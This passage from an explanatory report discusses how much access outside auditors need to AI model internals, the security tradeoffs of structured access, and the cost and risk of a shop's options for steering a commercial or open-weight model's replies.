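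*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. A test through text alone covers only the prompts the auditor thinks of. An auditor can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently, hidden states to look for the cause of a failure, and fine-tuning to look for abilities the model doesn't normally show. The paper says auditors should also get information about training data, design decisions and the company's own tests.

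Only activation access exposed the weakness in the hardened Llama model that Mishra and colleagues tested. Even if customers never get that access, the weakness is harmless only while the weights stay secure and nobody finds a prompt that exploits it. An auditor who knows about the weakness can at least judge whether the provider's security is good enough.

Security is the main argument against deeper access. Every auditor with access to internals is another person whose account an attacker could compromise, and the logit leak shows that an interface can reveal weights without sending them directly. To reduce these risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through an interface that never releases the weights, visit a secure site the company controls, or accept legal duties like those of financial auditors.

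Bucknall and Trager's proposal for *structured access* follows the same idea. A company gives vetted researchers the particular permissions their work needs, instead of choosing between public weights and a public API. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the remote service behind Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' software, shows that the technology works, but it provides little evidence about security because the models it serves already have public weights.

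The debate has since turned to what access auditors should be able to demand. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. In 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that combine access to the model with information about it, and argued that evaluators also need enough time. They think technical measures and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably manage the added security risk.

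Companies already grant some access based on who the customer is. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and it is testing its watermark detector with regulators, researchers, journalists and other approved groups. Neither programme gives access to hidden states, but both show that vetting is practical, so the harder problem is securing the interface.

### Comparing the deployer's options

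| Option | What it lets the shop do | Main drawback | What the shop keeps if the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | Use every steering method | The shop has to run the server, and a commercial model may answer better | The old model, for as long as the shop wants it |
| Use the provider's steering features | Impose schemas and, on some models, token biases | The provider decides what to offer and can withdraw it | Most schemas, but not biases tied to token numbers |
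| Pay for fine-tuning | Train the model on approved replies | No control over strength from one reply to the next | The training examples, but not the tuned model |
| Apply for secure research access | Possibly study hidden states | Intended for research, not for answering customers | What it has learned |
| Use text-only methods | Choose among replies or rewrite them | Extra replies or extra waiting | Test messages and the classifier for finished replies |

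Fine-tuning doesn't always beat text-only steering. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it did better than sentence-by-sentence selection on one dataset and worse on the other, and it cost more on both. Those prices and models are old, so the shop should get a current quote and run its own comparison.

The cost of text-only steering depends on how many messages need it. At the prices used earlier, a best-of-16 reply costs $0.04 and an ordinary reply costs $0.0025. At 10,000 messages a day, using best-of-16 for every reply would cost $400 a day. If only a tenth of the messages concern refunds, using it for those alone would reduce the total to $62.50 a day. To justify the switch, an open-weight model would have to cost less than that to run or give noticeably better control.

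The shop could also use a small classifier to send refund questions to an open-weight model with a guide at each step, and everything else to a commercial model. The guided server would then handle about 1,000 replies a day instead of 10,000. If the classifier misses a refund question, the commercial model will answer it without steering. The shop could reduce that risk by running its separate classifier for finished replies on both models' output.

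Whatever it chooses, the shop should plan for the commercial model to be retired. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, which gave customers two months to move. A shop that has already run its test messages on an open-weight fallback could switch within that time, even if the next commercial model no longer supports the shop's steering method.
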